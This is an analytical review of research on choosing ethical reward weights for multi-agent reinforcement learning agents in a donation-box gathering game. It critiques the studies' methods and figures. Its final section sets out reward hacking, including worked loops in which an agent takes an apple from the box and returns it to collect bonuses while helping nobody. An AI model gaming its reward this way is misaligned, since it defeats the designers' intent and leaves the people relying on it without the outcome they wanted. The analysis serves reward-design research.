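Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say they expected the less efficient agent to need more, but do not break down how much its slower gathering adds to the weight. The size of the effect can be worked out if the extra ethical return comes entirely from gifts. At a weight of 2.6, the bonus for a gift is 0.7 × 2.6 = 1.82. Since this is the point at which the less efficient agent breaks even, following the ethical policy must cost it about 1.82 in individual return per gift, including 1 for the apple itself. For the efficient agent the figure is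 1.12. (Both figures discount later gifts in the same way as later rewards.)

The computed weight was 2.2 with a one-apple box and 1.9 with a fifteen-apple box. The weight rises and then falls as the box gets larger, and the paper does not explain why.

Finding the weights took only about an hour per environment on a 12-core computer because the researchers simplified the game. They replaced an agent's exact number of apples with four categories (none, fewer than k, exactly k, more than k) and treated the contents of the box similarly. This cut the number of states from more than five million to 18,432.

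The simplification also weakens the link between the theorems and the experiment. An agent with three apples and an agent with nine are in the same category, but one more apple brings only the agent with nine to the threshold of ten. What happens next therefore depends on the exact number of apples, which the simplified state leaves out, so the simplified game does not strictly have the Markov property that the theorems assume. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues acknowledge that the categories lose information, but not this consequence.

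### Searching for a weight in larger games

The exact method is impractical for games with many more states. It also assumes that agents can observe the whole environment and that learning reaches the best policy, neither of which is realistic for neural networks in a large game.

Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tried a shortcut in 2024. They trained agents at a weight of 10 to get a reference policy and again at a weight of 0. For each agent they then calculated the weight at which the two policies have the same weighted return, and took the largest. In a game with five agents, the agent that set the weight had these returns:

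| Weight in training | Individual return | Ethical return |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | −164.65 | 15.33 |
| **0** | −125.33 | −0.28 |

Under the ethical policy, this agent loses 39.32 in individual return and gains 15.61 in ethical return, and dividing the loss by the gain gives a weight of about 2.5. The researchers rounded this up to 2.6, trained the agents again, and found ethical returns close to those at a weight of 10. The same procedure gave a weight of 2.8 for a game with three agents.

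Unlike the exact calculation, this one lets the other agents' behaviour change. At a weight of 0 nobody gives anything away, while at a weight of 10 the efficient agents fill the box. In the three-agent game, one poor agent's individual return was −499.84 at weight 0 and −253.67 at weight 10. By the formula, that agent needs no incentive, but much of the improvement comes from its neighbour's donations and would remain if the poor agent behaved badly. The last round of training supports the claim that 2.6 and 2.8 are high enough, but it does not show that they are close to the minimum, because the only lower weight the researchers tried was 0.

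In their 2025 paper, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues replaced the formula with a search. They used a gathering game with five agents, a fifteen-apple box, a survival threshold of 40 and more than 10⁶⁴ states. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick an apple, and inefficient agents in 15%. The game has two versions, one with two efficient agents and one with four.

The researchers developed an algorithm called MALPPO to find the reference policy. It extends a single-agent lexicographic method to several agents by training them with a shared critic, a network that estimates returns from all the agents' observations.

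The search for the weight starts with the range from 0 to 10. The researchers set the weight to the midpoint, 5, and train agents using a standard algorithm for a single reward. They then add up the agents' ethical returns and compare the total with that of the reference policy. If the totals differ by less than 4, the weight is high enough and the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the upper half. It stops when the range is no wider than 0.2.

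The paper reports the final ranges, which determine the whole sequence of tests:

| Test | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5: high enough | 5: high enough |
| **2** | 2.5: high enough | 2.5: high enough |
| **3** | 1.25: too low | 1.25: too low |
| **4** | 1.875: too low | 1.875: high enough |
| **5** | 2.1875: too low | 1.5625: too low |
| **6** | 2.34375: too low | 1.71875: high enough |

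Mayoral-Macau and colleagues chose an ethical weight of 2.5 for the version with two efficient agents and 1.71875 for the version with four. Each version required seven training runs, one for the reference policy and six for the search. They put the total at 420 million training steps for both versions, and hope to reduce the computation the search requires.

The resulting weights depend on the tolerance of 4, and a stricter test might have led to higher ones. The agents' ethical returns under the reference policy total about 40 in the first version and 29 in the second, so a policy could fall short by roughly 10% or 14% and still pass. Because the test uses a total, one agent's high ethical return can also offset another's low one. In the version with four efficient agents, the inefficient agent's ethical return fell from 0.83 under the reference policy to 0.00 in the finished environment,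 while the total hardly changed.

Binary search also assumes that every weight above some threshold works and every weight below it fails. This follows from the theory if agents find the best policy, but neural networks may not find it. If a training run failed at a sufficient weight, the search would permanently discard all lower weights.

### Why the smallest weight

In theory, a designer could simply choose a very large weight. The best-ethical policy is optimal at any weight above the minimum, so an agent that learned perfectly would gather as many apples at a weight of 100 as at 2.6.

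Actual learners do worse. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that weights of 5 or more reduced individual returns noticeably and improved ethical returns only marginally. The 2024 results from Mayoral Macau and colleagues point the same way in the five-agent game but not in the smaller one. These are the returns of the agents that gave most:

| Agent | Weight | Individual return | Ethical return |
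|---|---|---|---|
| **Five-agent game, first efficient agent** | 10 | −137.98 | 20.92 |
| | 2.6 | −124.56 | 20.93 |
| **Five-agent game, second efficient agent** | 10 | −164.65 | 15.33 |
| | 2.6 | −138.02 | 15.95 |
| **Three-agent game, efficient agent** | 10 | −98.18 | 19.61 |
| | 2.8 | −100.78 | 18.78 |

In the five-agent game, both efficient agents were better off at the lower weight, with no loss of ethical return. In the three-agent game, the efficient agent did slightly better on both measures at a weight of 10.

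The 2024 paper suggests that very large rewards can make the updates to a neural network unstable, and that the agent may end up ignoring its individual objective. At a weight of 100, a gift would bring a bonus of 70 and an apple only 1, so an agent would have little incentive to gather efficiently.

The researchers also have practical reasons to keep the weight low. Rewards may cost money once agents are in use, so a high weight could be expensive. They also want to change the agents' original task no more than necessary, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes as interfering as little as possible with the learning process.

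But the smallest sufficient weight leaves almost no margin for error. At a weight of 0.71 in the single-agent garbage game, the weighted return, calculated from the published returns, is 2.294 for taking the garbage to the bin and 2.282 for only avoiding the other agent. An agent whose estimates were off by 1% could easily prefer the wrong policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that their Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes, but it used a table of exact entries in a tiny game. For neural networks in a large game, a weight somewhat above the minimum seems safer, and the 2025 results allow one between 2.5 and 5.

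### Designing the environment or the agent

A designer could also skip the weight and give agents both rewards separately, with a lexicographic algorithm that puts ethics first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call this the *agent-centric* approach. They prefer their own *environment-designer* approach because a single reward is simpler to learn from and because a designer may not control how other people's agents learn. The owners of those agents could choose a different algorithm. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues borrow this concern from mechanism design, the branch of economics that sets rules for participants whose preferences it cannot change.

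A lexicographic version of Q-learning, tested in the gathering game with a five-apple box, ranks the ethical and individual rewards instead of weighting them. When both agents ranked the ethical reward first, both survived and the box filled up, but the efficient agent ended with about five fewer apples than under the weighted reward. When both ranked their individual reward first, neither used the box and only the efficient agent survived.

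The second result was predictable, since agents told to rank ethics last had no reason to donate. The first is more informative and fairly favourable to the agent-centric approach, because the agents behaved ethically without anyone having to compute a weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues attribute the five missing apples to using a single-agent algorithm, which is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in a game with several agents. However, ordinary Q-learning is also a single-agent algorithm and did better, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

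The embedding methods rely on lexicographic learning to find the reference policy, so designers who control the training could stop once they have that policy. In the 2025 experiment, this would have taken one training run for each version of the game instead of seven. The further runs are worthwhile mainly when somebody else will train the agents. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give this case as their motivation, pointing out that an agent that receives only the combined reward cannot rank its two parts differently.

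That protection is limited, because an outsider who can choose the learning algorithm may also be able to choose the reward, and could train an agent on a reward that counts only apples. The designer's weight then affects the agent only if the designer controls something its owner wants, such as payments and fines on a trading platform. Every bonus there costs real money, which strengthens the case for keeping the weight low.

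## What agents learned with a donation box

Once a designer has an ethical weight, they can train agents on the combined reward and observe their behavior. Researchers did this in three experiments with the Ethical Gathering Game, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each time, they also trained agents on the individual reward alone for comparison.

The main measure is the share of test games in which every agent "survives", meaning that each has reached its survival threshold by the end. The word is misleading because no agent dies or leaves the game.

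| Experiment | Agents (efficient ones) | Apples needed | Box holds | All survive, no ethical reward | All survive, ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 2 (1) | 10 | 1, 5 or 15 | 40% | 100% |
| **2024, smaller map** | 3 (1) | 15 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| **2024, larger map** | 5 (2) | 15 | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| **2025, few efficient agents** | 5 (2) | 40 | 15 | 10% | 100% |
| **2025, many efficient agents** | 5 (4) | 40 | 15 | 66% | 98% |

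### From two agents to five

In 2023 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gave each of two agents its own Q-learning table and trained them together for 60,000 episodes of 1,500 steps, which took 24 hours for each version of the game. They then tested the trained agents in 50 games of 400 steps. The researchers estimate that 20 to 60 apples grow in a test game, depending on how long agents stand on the apple cells, and the two agents together need 20. Without the ethical reward, the efficient agent ended with 34.5 apples on average and the less efficient one with 8.5. There were enough apples for both, and the less efficient agent went short only because the other took so many.

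In 2024 Mayoral Macau and colleagues moved the game to much larger maps, 16 by 16 cells for three agents and 16 by 32 for five. Each agent saw only the nine-by-nine area around it. Neural networks replaced the tables, and each agent learned independently with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a policy can change in one update. Training lasted 80,000 episodes of 500 steps, and the survival rates were measured over 1,000 test games.

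The 2024 version also changed what efficiency meant. In 2023 it mattered only when both agents stepped onto the same apple, which the efficient agent then won. In 2024 an inefficient agent usually failed to pick an apple even when it was alone. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) republished the five-agent case with the same figures and added that an apple is lost when an inefficient agent fails to pick it, so each failed attempt reduces the supply for everyone.

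The other 2025 experiment, by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, used a threshold of 40 apples. For the final test, they dropped the shared critic and let each agent learn independently with its own networks, as agents belonging to different owners might. They averaged the results over 2,000 test games.

All five agents survived in 66% of games with four efficient agents and no ethical reward. This does not support the paper's claim that, in both versions of the game, inefficient agents cannot survive unless efficient agents help them. The ethical reward made more difference when there were few efficient agents, raising the rate at which all five survived by 90 percentage points.

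### Securing oneself, then giving

In all three experiments, the agents learned roughly the best-ethical policy described earlier. They gathered enough for themselves first, donated any surplus until the box was full, and took from the box only when in need.

In one game that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trace, with a five-apple box, the efficient agent donated between steps 96 and 209, and its neighbour took apples between steps 97 and 181. The less efficient agent can also become a donor. In a game with a fifteen-apple box, it reached its own threshold and then donated at steps 220 and 267.

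The agents that Mayoral Macau and colleagues trained never incurred the penalty for taking without need in 1,000 test games on either map.

A box with room for one apple was enough for both agents to survive in every 2023 test game. The box's capacity doesn't limit the total number of apples donated, because an efficient agent can donate another each time its neighbour takes one.

### More equality, fewer apples

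The larger boxes did reduce inequality. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured it with the Gini ratio, which runs from 0, when both agents have the same number of apples, to 1, when one agent has them all. For two agents, their version is the difference between the agents' holdings divided by the sum, not counting apples in the box.

The table gives their average results at the end of a game. The two rows of totals are sums of the paper's figures and do not appear in it.

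| | No ethical reward | Box of 1 | Box of 5 | Box of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Less efficient agent** | 8.5 | 15.5 | 15.1 | 12.4 |
| **More efficient agent** | 34.5 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| **Held by the two agents** | 43.0 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
| **Left in the box** | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 14.9 |
| **All apples** | 43.0 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| **Gini ratio** | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

As inequality first falls, from 0.6 to 0.28, the richer agent loses 7 apples and the poorer agent gains 7, so their combined holdings stay at 43. The rest of the fall, from 0.28 to 0.08, occurs between the smallest box and the largest. Both agents lose apples over this range, 12.9 for the richer and 3.1 for the poorer, and almost all of them end up in the box.

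Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that inequality falls mostly because a larger box takes longer to fill. This explanation is correct but incomplete. Both agents stop accumulating apples while they fill the box, and the richer agent forgoes more because it would have accumulated more. The poorer agent also forgoes apples, because it earns the same bonus for giving once it has a surplus.

Agents in this game never eat their apples, so an agent with ten cannot become needy again unless it gives some away. Once both agents have reached ten, the norm forbids either to take from the box, and the apples in it are of no use to anyone. If agents ate apples and had bad seasons, the same 15 apples might be a sensible reserve.

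In these experiments, the apples left in the box are lost. If the 14.9 apples in the largest box were shared equally, the agents would have about 19.9 and 22.1. The Gini ratio would be 0.05, lower than with any of the three boxes, and the poorer agent would have more apples than in any of the experiments.

Philosophers know this pattern from the *levelling-down objection* to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, then making the rich poorer improves things in one respect, even when the poor gain nothing. Critics find this absurd. Their usual example is a world where some people are blind, and blinding the rest would make everyone equal. Egalitarians can reply that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down may be better in one way and still worse overall.

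If that reply is right, a designer cannot use the Gini ratio to decide which box is best. The fifteen-apple box has the best ratio, but a designer who cares most about the poorer agent should choose the one-apple box, which leaves that agent with 15.5 apples. A designer who only wants both agents to reach ten apples has no reason to prefer any of the three boxes, because both agents survived every test game with each one.

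### Surviving after a long time in need

A survival rate also leaves out how long an agent was in need before it reached the threshold. The individual return includes this, since every step below the threshold costs 1. These are the individual returns that Mayoral Macau and colleagues report for the five-agent game, with the changes worked out from them:

| Agent | No ethical reward | Ethical weight 2.6 | Change |
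|---|---|---|---|
| **First efficient agent** | −92.82 | −124.56 | −31.74 |
| **Second efficient agent** | −125.33 | −138.02 | −12.69 |
| **First inefficient agent** | −498.88 | −294.13 | +204.75 |
| **Second inefficient agent** | −499.51 | −323.51 | +176.00 |
| **Third inefficient agent** | −498.55 | −261.98 | +236.57 |

A game lasts 500 steps, so a return near −499 means the agent was in need throughout and gathered almost nothing. With the ethical reward, the three inefficient agents together gained 617, while the two efficient agents lost 44. Much of this difference comes from the reward table, because a donor loses 1 once for each apple given away, while a recipient who is short of apples loses 1 at every step.

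This is a large improvement for the recipients, and it is better evidence that they benefited than the survival rate is. But all three still spent more than half of the game in need, even though the survival rate was 100%.

The returns also imply that the three inefficient agents got nearly all the apples they needed from donations. Returns this close to −500 must be undiscounted sums, so dividing the ethical returns by 0.7 gives the number of donations, about 53 per game. The box was nearly always full at the end, with ten apples in it, which leaves about 43 for the recipients. The three inefficient agents needed 45 between them to reach their thresholds.

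In the 2025 experiment, recipients did worse than they could have. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues compared the agents trained on the combined reward with their lexicographic reference policy. The table shows individual returns. The totals and the efficient agents' average of 19.6 are calculated from the results for each agent, but the paper gives that average as 19.92.

| | Reference policy | Trained on the combined reward |
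|---|---|---|
| **Few efficient agents: efficient, average** | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| **Few efficient agents: inefficient, average** | −7.8 | −9.8 |
| **Few efficient agents: total of all five** | 29.1 | 24.0 |
| **Many efficient agents: efficient, average** | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| **Many efficient agents: the inefficient agent** | −7.9 | −18.1 |
| **Many efficient agents: total of all five** | 67.2 | 60.4 |

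On average, the efficient agents got better individual returns with the newly trained policies than with the reference policy. The inefficient agents and the group as a whole did worse in both versions of the game, so the claim by Mayoral-Macau and colleagues that the new policies achieve better individual returns holds only for the efficient agents.

The single inefficient agent among four efficient ones had the largest drop, from −7.9 to −18.1. Its group survived in 98% of games, compared with 99% under the reference policy, so the survival rate barely reflects this drop. The researchers attribute it to the efficient agents learning to gather more apples in the same time, which left fewer for the inefficient agent. This fits the direction of the changes, but the inefficient agent lost 10.2 while the four efficient agents together gained only 3.4. Competition for apples could produce such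 a gap, because an apple taken by an efficient agent adds 1 to its return but may leave a needy agent below the threshold for many more steps.

The training method may also have contributed. Under the reference policy, all five agents shared one policy network, so the inefficient agent could benefit from what the others had learned. In the final test, each agent had its own network, so the inefficient agent had to learn from its own experience, and 85% of its attempts to pick an apple failed. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues mention the separate networks only to explain why agents of the same type differ more in the final test. Training the reference algorithm with separate networks would help tell the two explanations apart.

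The procedure could not have caught the problem, because the search for a weight checks only the agents' total ethical return. The paper also gives no individual returns for agents trained without the ethical reward, so it is unclear whether the inefficient agent's −18.1 is better or worse than what it would have received among selfish neighbours. The higher survival rate suggests that it is better.

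### A learner that puts ethics first

In a bachelor's thesis at the University of Barcelona, *Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning*, Torquet Luna (2024) tested the game with agents that keep the two rewards separate. Torquet Luna adapted a single-agent lexicographic version of PPO so that several agents could learn with it independently. The test used the same grid and threshold as the 2023 experiment and a five-apple box. One agent succeeded in 85% of its attempts to pick an apple and the other in 20%. For comparison, Torquet Luna trained agents with ordinary PPO on a combined reward with an ethical weight of 10.

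The thesis reports 20 separate training runs for each method, with 1,000 test games after each run. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 papers describe how results vary between test games, but not how they would vary if the agents were trained again.

| | Lexicographic: efficient agent | Lexicographic: inefficient agent | Ordinary: efficient agent | Ordinary: inefficient agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average step at which it reached ten apples** | 108 | 209 | 111 | 207 |
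| **Games in which it did not survive, of 20,000** | 13 | 15 | 18 | 24 |
| **Missed chances to donate, per game** | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The two methods led to almost the same behaviour. With either one, agents never took from the box when they had enough and never gave when they were in need. The lexicographic agents failed to survive slightly less often, but that difference looks unreliable in the thesis's figures for individual runs. One run of ordinary PPO accounts for 10 of the efficient agent's 18 failures and 13 of the inefficient agent's 24. Most of the inefficient agent's missed donations also come from three runs. A researcher who trained the agents only once could have got one of these runs and drawn a different conclusion.

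As in the larger games, the agent receiving donations waited a long time. With the lexicographic method, this inefficient agent reached ten apples about 100 steps after the efficient one. Its individual reward averaged −208, compared with −78 for the efficient agent, but it survived in more than 99.9% of games.

Torquet Luna considers it an advantage of the lexicographic method that nobody has to compute an ethical weight. The experiment only partly supports this, because the algorithm still adds an ethical and an individual learning signal at each update and weights the ethical one at least twice as heavily. The ethical signal's share rises further when ethical learning becomes unstable. Torquet Luna chose these settings after an extensive search.

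Judging from the thesis's figures, the ethical reward also seems to have already included the factor of 10. The efficient agent's ethical reward averaged 102.3 per game, which would mean 146 gifts at 0.7 per gift. But three apple cells that each refill with a probability of 5% per step should produce fewer than 80 apples in 500 steps. With the factor of 10, each gift earns 7, and the average comes to a plausible 14.6 gifts. The lexicographic agents therefore probably learned from a reward that was already weighted towards ethics, and the experiment does not show how they would have done without that weighting.

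### Games, norms and mistakes still to test

All these experiments use the same game and the same moral value, and they come from overlapping teams centred on Barcelona. Two of the researchers behind the 2023 paper supervised the thesis. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that suitable games with ethical objectives do not yet exist and will have to be built first. They propose an ethical version of Cleanup, in which some agents must sometimes stop collecting apples to maintain the water supply that the apples depend on.

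Cleanup would be a harder test because the theory behind the ethical weight requires a single policy that is best whatever the other agents do. In the gathering game, an agent with a surplus can donate whenever the box has room, regardless of its neighbours' behaviour. It is much less clear that such a policy exists in Cleanup, where whether an agent should leave its apples to clean depends on how many others are already cleaning.

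That part of the theory has not been tested directly, even in the gathering game. In every experiment, the agents trained and played alongside others with the same reward, and no trained donor played alongside an agent that empties the box regardless of need.

The researchers also did not test a norm that people disagree about. They assumed that beneficence means sharing one's surplus and leaving donations to the needy, and did not compare this with a duty to give or a higher threshold for need. No experiment includes a second moral value that might conflict with beneficence. Mayoral Macau and colleagues list combining several values as future work.

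No experiment uses a deliberately wrong ethical reward. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues warn that if a malicious designer supplied one, agents would maximise it "as if it actually was morally good knowledge". Their method would compute a weight for such a reward in the same way, because it cannot check whether the reward is correct. An honest mistake would have the same effect. Ethical returns could not reveal the error, because agents that successfully pursue a mistaken reward score highly on it. Survival rates and apple counts might reveal it, since neither depends on the designer's definition of ethical.

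## Earning the bonus without helping anyone

In the Ethical Gathering Game, an agent receives the same donation bonus for putting an apple in the box whether a needy neighbour takes it or nobody ever does. In an average game with the largest box, 14.9 apples were left unused, and their donors had earned about 10.4 in bonuses for them before weighting.

The designers expected agents to fill the box, so this was waste rather than misbehaviour. *Reward hacking*, which is more serious, means obtaining high specified reward through behaviour the designer did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In the gathering game, an agent would be reward hacking if it kept earning the donation bonus without leaving any apples for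 anyone. Whether it can do this depends on small details of the rules, such as how large the bonus is compared with the penalty.

### Rewards that rank policies differently

Skalse and colleagues compare a *true reward*, which measures what the designer cares about, with a *proxy*, which is the reward the agent receives. They call the pair *hackable* if some two policies A and B satisfy both of these conditions:

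true return of A < true return of B

proxy return of A > proxy return of B

A learner that switches from policy B to policy A increases its proxy reward but makes the outcome worse. Policy A need not be the best policy under the proxy. The definition covers any pair of policies a learner might move between, because learning algorithms often settle on suboptimal policies and better training can suddenly produce new behaviour.

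Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| True value of each room | Robot's reward for each room | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the robot prefers the attic to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the robot prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen |

A designer can sometimes safely leave out a room or ignore differences between rooms, but it is hard to tell in advance when.

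The general results are mixed. A policy's return is a sum over states and actions, in which each reward counts in proportion to how often the policy collects it. If agents may choose actions at random with any probabilities, they can vary these frequencies almost freely, and two rewards that weigh them differently will disagree about some pair of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem: on a large enough set of policies, two rewards that are not constant can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. On a finite set, such as the deterministic policies of a finite game, a different but unhackable proxy does exist, provided the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. (The 2026 paper adds this condition as a correction.)

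A bonus for giving is clearly hackable if the true aim is to keep neighbours out of need. An agent earns five bonuses for giving away five apples that a needy neighbour uses, and ten for putting the same apple into the box ten times. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since a hackable proxy may still be safe if learners never reach the bad policies. They cite a 2022 study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

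### Paying for a means

The purpose of giving is for other agents to have enough apples. Designers often reward a means such as giving, rather than its end, because the end comes late and gives a learner little guidance. One might expect this to do little harm, since an agent that pursues the means should usually reach the end too.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that rewarding a means to a goal can go badly wrong. In their three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. From there it reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a large reward, M, and leads back to the common state. The designer wants the agent to keep cycling through all three states, but also gives it a small reward, M/20,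 for being in the intermediate state.

Suppose M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper.) One trip round then takes 102 steps:

| | Specified reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep going round** | (5 + 100) / 102 = 1.03 | (−1 + 100) / 102 = 0.97 |
| **Stay in the intermediate state** | 5 | −1 |

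The agent does best by staying in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends has this effect in their example when M is large enough and the common state is slow enough to leave. They leave a more general theorem to future work, but identify an environment as vulnerable when the agent can only rarely reach the states that are valuable in themselves and can often visit states that are useful as a means but have little value in themselves.

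In the gathering game, a neighbour normally crosses its survival threshold only once, because agents do not eat their apples. A donor, however, can use the donation box at every step, and it gains nothing from giving an apple away except the bonus. But the game also penalises an agent for taking apples it does not need, and this penalty has to stop the donor from donating indefinitely.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

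Reward designers met this problem in the 1990s, when they added rewards to help agents learn faster, a practice called *reward shaping*. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates it with a bicycle that loses 1 at every step and gains 100 when it reaches its goal. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, riding back and forth for long enough earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in a 1998 experiment. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

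The solution is to take back 3 for every step away from the goal. Riding forward and back then costs 2, as it did before the designer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of this solution. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

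F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along any path from s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the total depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

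The result extends to games. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also prove this. The agents may still reach a different equilibrium, because the extra rewards affect what they explore. Devlin and Kudenko note that some earlier multi-agent work used other kinds of shaping, which could have let agents collect extra reward by cycling through the same states.

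An ethical reward cannot take this safe form, because its purpose is to change the equilibria. Suppose a designer set the potential at 0.7 for each apple in the box. Ignoring discounting, a donor would gain 0.7 when it gave an apple and lose 0.7 when the apple left the box, even if a needy neighbour took it, so the bonus would give it no new reason to donate. A bonus that does persuade agents to donate must leave them with some reward that a later loss does not cancel, so the designer has to check that they cannot keep collecting it by repeating a cycle of actions.

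### Taking an apple and giving it back

The donation box allows a two-step loop. Suppose an agent has exactly k apples and the box contains at least one. The agent takes an apple, which the norm forbids, and gives it back at the next step. By then it has k + 1 apples and the box has room, so it earns the bonus. Afterwards the agent and the box hold as many apples as before.

The calculations that follow use the published rules of the game but do not appear in the papers. Under the 2023 rules, taking an apple from the box earns no individual reward, so the first step brings −w. The second step brings Ew − 1, where E is the bonus and the 1 is the usual loss for giving up an apple. The discounted return from one loop is

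−w + γ(Ew − 1) = (γE − 1)w − γ

The agent could also stay still and earn 0, so the loop is worthwhile only if this return is positive. With the paper's discount factor of 0.8:

| Bonus E | Return from one loop | Loop is worthwhile when w is |
|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | −0.44w − 0.8 | never |
| **1.25** | −0.8 | never |
| **1.5** | 0.2w − 0.8 | above 4 |
| **2.34** | 0.872w − 0.8 | above about 0.92 |

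With the published bonus of 0.7, the loop always yields a net loss, and a higher ethical weight increases that loss. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report no such behaviour in their trained agents, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect it.

Under the rules as printed, the size of the bonus matters. With a bonus of 2.34 and any weight above about 0.92, an agent with nothing better to do should keep taking an apple and giving it back. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use this same bonus to illustrate their theorem that the size does not matter.

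The theorem itself is not at fault. It assumes that each agent has one policy that achieves both the best possible penalty total and the best possible bonus total. If the same policy is best on both, a designer can rescale either total without changing which policy wins. In the gathering game, no policy is best on both. Suppose both agents have exactly k apples, the box is full, and the neighbour stands still, as it did when the researchers computed their reference policy. The discounted totals from then on, before weighting, are:

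| | Penalties | Bonuses if E = 0.7 | Sum | Bonuses if E = 2.34 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave the box alone** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Repeat the loop forever** | −2.78 | 1.56 | −1.22 | 5.20 | 2.42 |

An agent that never breaks the norm cannot earn any bonus here, because the box stays full, while an agent that breaks it at every other step earns plenty. So no policy can have both the smallest penalty total and the largest bonus total, however large each bonus is. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that giving away any surplus while the box has room earns the largest possible bonus total, but they overlook that an agent can take apples out to make room for more gifts.

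The embedding procedure still worked at 0.7 because it ranks policies by the sum of the two totals, and looping has the lower sum. At 2.34, looping has the higher sum, so the procedure would take it as the reference policy and calculate an ethical weight that makes agents learn to loop.

A designer who chose the weight by hand could avoid this. At a weight of 0.78, a bonus of 2.34 is worth 1.82 to the agent, the same as a bonus of 0.7 at the published weight of 2.6. The agent then loses 0.12 per loop. But increasing the weight by about 18% would make looping a net gain, and a designer might easily see such an increase as a harmless safety margin.

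It is safer to keep the discounted bonus for a gift below the penalty for the violation that makes the gift possible. The 2022 rules for converting norms into rewards happen to do this for the loop above, because they set the violation penalty at 1 and cap the bonus for an action at 1.

### One apple at the threshold

Under the 2023 rules, an agent with exactly k apples incurs a penalty for taking but earns no bonus for giving. This asymmetry prevents another loop.

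Mayoral Macau and colleagues changed the individual reward in 2024 so that an apple from the box earns 1, like an apple from the ground. They also describe the bonus as going to agents that donate "if they have enough apples to survive". An agent with exactly k apples does have enough, so a programmer who followed this wording literally would pay the bonus at k as well as above it. An agent at the threshold could then do the following:

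| Action | Apples before acting | Individual reward | Weighted ethical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Donate an apple** | k | −1 for giving it up | +0.7w |
| **Take it back** | k − 1 | −1 for being in need, +1 for the apple | 0 |

The agent gives itself into need, and because it is now needy, it can take the apple back without penalty. Without discounting, each cycle brings

0.7w − 1

Each cycle would earn the agent a positive reward at any weight above 1.43. With the weights used in 2024, the reward would be 0.82 at 2.6 and 0.96 at 2.8. The agent would break no norm, but it would help nobody unless a neighbour happened to take the apple during the cycle.

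The published results suggest that the trained agents did not do this. An agent that spent half of a 500-step game in this cycle would make 125 gifts and earn an ethical return of 87.5, whereas the highest that Mayoral Macau and colleagues report is 20.93. Their program may award the bonus only above k, other donors may have kept the box too full for the cycle to work, or the agents may not have discovered it.

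The exact rule would have mattered in 2023 too. If the bonus had also applied at k, the same cycle would have earned 0.7w − 1.8 with the discount factor of 0.8, even though taking an apple from the box earned nothing. That total is positive when w is above about 2.57, and w was 2.6 for the five-apple box.

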